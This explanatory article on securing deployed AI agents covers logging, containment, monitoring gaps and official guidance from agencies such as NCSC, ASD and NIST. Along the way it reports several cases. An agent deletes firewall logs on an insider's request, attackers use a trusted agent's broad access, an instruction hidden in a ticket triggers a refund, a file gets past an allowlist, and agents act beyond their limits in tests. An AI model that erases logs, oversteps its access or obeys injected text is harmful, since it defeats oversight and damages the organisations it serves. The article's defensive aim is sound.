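Restarting agents needs as much care as stopping them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US government bodies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's experience in July supports this advice. The company rebuilt its package service and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet the same day.

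### What the log has to contain

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and who authorised it. A log entry such as "parser-agent installed a package" is not enough to establish either. The table applies OpenAI's minimum log contents to an invented attempt by the parser agent.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the work | The developer who assigned the bug |
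| The agent and its task | Parser agent, release 12; fix bug 318 and open a draft |
| The relevant context and policy | The README file, version 41; package policy, version 7 |
| The action and its destination | Request an unapproved package from the package server |
| Approvals and decisions | No approval on record; the package server refused |
| The result | Nothing installed |
| A link to other security records | Request number shared with the package server's log |

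The first two rows and the approvals together show whether the action was authorised. If the log named the developer but not the task, an investigator could not tell whether the developer had asked for a new package. The result matters because an attempt that a limit blocked needs a different response from one that succeeded.

Records from an access gateway show which action the agent attempted and with what authority. Software on the machine shows the machine's state at the time, and the harness can often help explain the action's purpose. That explanation deserves less trust when it comes from the model, as it partly did at PocketOS.

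Recording everything has drawbacks. ASD notes that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find, and full prompts may contain personal data. OpenAI would keep references and details of decisions while storing as little of the content as possible. A reference is useful only if investigators can still retrieve what the agent read, so the example gives the README's version number.

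The agent must also not be able to change the log. In one of ASD's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from outside the IT team. ASD advises giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them before it is carried out.

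### How isolation hid Cowork from security staff

Cowork's virtual machine also keeps out endpoint detection and response software, which companies run to watch employees' computers for suspicious activity. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their software showed only a single opaque process and not the commands the agent was running inside it.

Anthropic concedes that exporting event logs afterwards is not live monitoring, and advises other developers to plan early for discussing this limitation with customers. Logs retrieved an hour after a theft can help explain it, but they arrive too late to help anyone interrupt it. Relying on exported logs also fits poorly with the NCSC's call for real-time monitoring of higher-risk activity.

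A company can keep the isolation and still regain some visibility. The services that Cowork connects to can record each request as it arrives, and the company can watch those records live. It would still miss what the agent does with files inside the virtual machine, so the map should show, for each path, which monitor would detect the action and how soon.

### What official guidance asks for

The six agencies sort agent risks into five classes and give an invented example of each. These classes only partly match the five parts of the boundary.

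| Risk class | ASD's example | Closest parts |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has far more access than it needs | Inherited permissions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old authorisation decisions | Tools, permissions and verification |
| Behaviour | An update agent deletes firewall logs on request | Model and permissions |
| Structural | Agents pass on false information and choose a harmful tool | Tools and workflow |
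| Accountability | Nobody can trace a wrong payment through a chain of agents | Workflow and logging |

To avoid delays, the company in the procurement example gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually begin to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alert because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

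Tools, permissions, workflow and verification all contribute to this failure. A better model might refuse some of the attacker's requests, but it would not narrow the agent's access or make anyone review that access again.

The support-agent example closely resembles the shop. A company adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles tickets, without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would have blocked the first step, and better separation between the agents would have made it harder to reach billing and refunds.

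The guidance addresses all five parts and contains more than 100 recommended practices, but it does not rank the practices. It lists injection filters alongside hard limits without marking which would still work if an attacker controlled the model. ASD's suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes looks weak, because Yang found that two model reviewers were equivalent to only about 1.3 independent layers.

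The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* connects the advice to AISI's tests in July, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The advice starts with how much autonomy the agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels: the agent suggests actions for a person to take, acts with a person approving each step, or acts alone. More autonomy calls for stronger controls.

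For higher-risk agents, the NCSC recommends sandboxes, a network that blocks connections by default, and either allowlists or service-aware proxies. The Cowork upload is a good reason to prefer the proxies where a service has many customers at one address. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that companies should count API keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of the blast radius. This advice covers permissions, verification and the execution environment well but, as reported, offers less on memory and on work that one agent hands to another.

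OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges, which correspond to the model, the tools and the permissions. A general list like this is useful for step 3 because it includes attacks that a team might not think of, but it can't include facts about a particular deployment, such as who owns the agent or what starts when the agent opens a draft.

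The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Their definition of a control incident includes only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If the shop's agent paid a refund because of an instruction hidden in a ticket, that would not count as a control incident, so the shop needs a broader definition for its own incident plan.

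Most of this guidance is likely to change. The NCSC says formal guidance will replace its August advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), its edition of the joint guidance, in July and modified it on 10 September. ASD has also published an update on harnesses, the layer that Liu proposes to govern separately.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

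In May, the six agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggested considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. In August, ASD also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

This limit makes most sense as a starting point until security practices and standards mature. Read strictly, it would rule out the shop's agent, which handles home addresses and money. But the same guidance recommends expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and describes how people should approve its high-stakes actions. A July notice from ASD (2026) likewise tells organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding.

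Anthropic argues that companies can justify using agents more widely when they can cap the damage. It provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. It adds that companies lose more by not using agents as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team. Anthropic sells these agents, but it does not think limits can contain every risk. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the possible damage was too great.

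The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the risk of a task depends on the limits around it. Answering tickets is high risk if the agent can open every customer's account and send replies that nobody has checked. The same work could reasonably count as moderate or low risk if the agent's credential opens only one account and its refunds are capped each day. A company should therefore test the limits and judge the risk by the largest effect the agent can still complete, rather than by the name of the task.

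People still disagree about how much evidence a company needs before it relies on those limits. Anthropic trusted Cowork's allowlist until PromptArmor sent a file through it. A power company, where one failure could cut off power to a city, has good reason to follow the agencies' caution even when its own tests go well. The company with the parser agent can move sooner, since a bad draft is easy to discard. Before letting the agent merge its own fixes, it should test that the repository blocks a forbidden change and successfully stop the agent in a drill.
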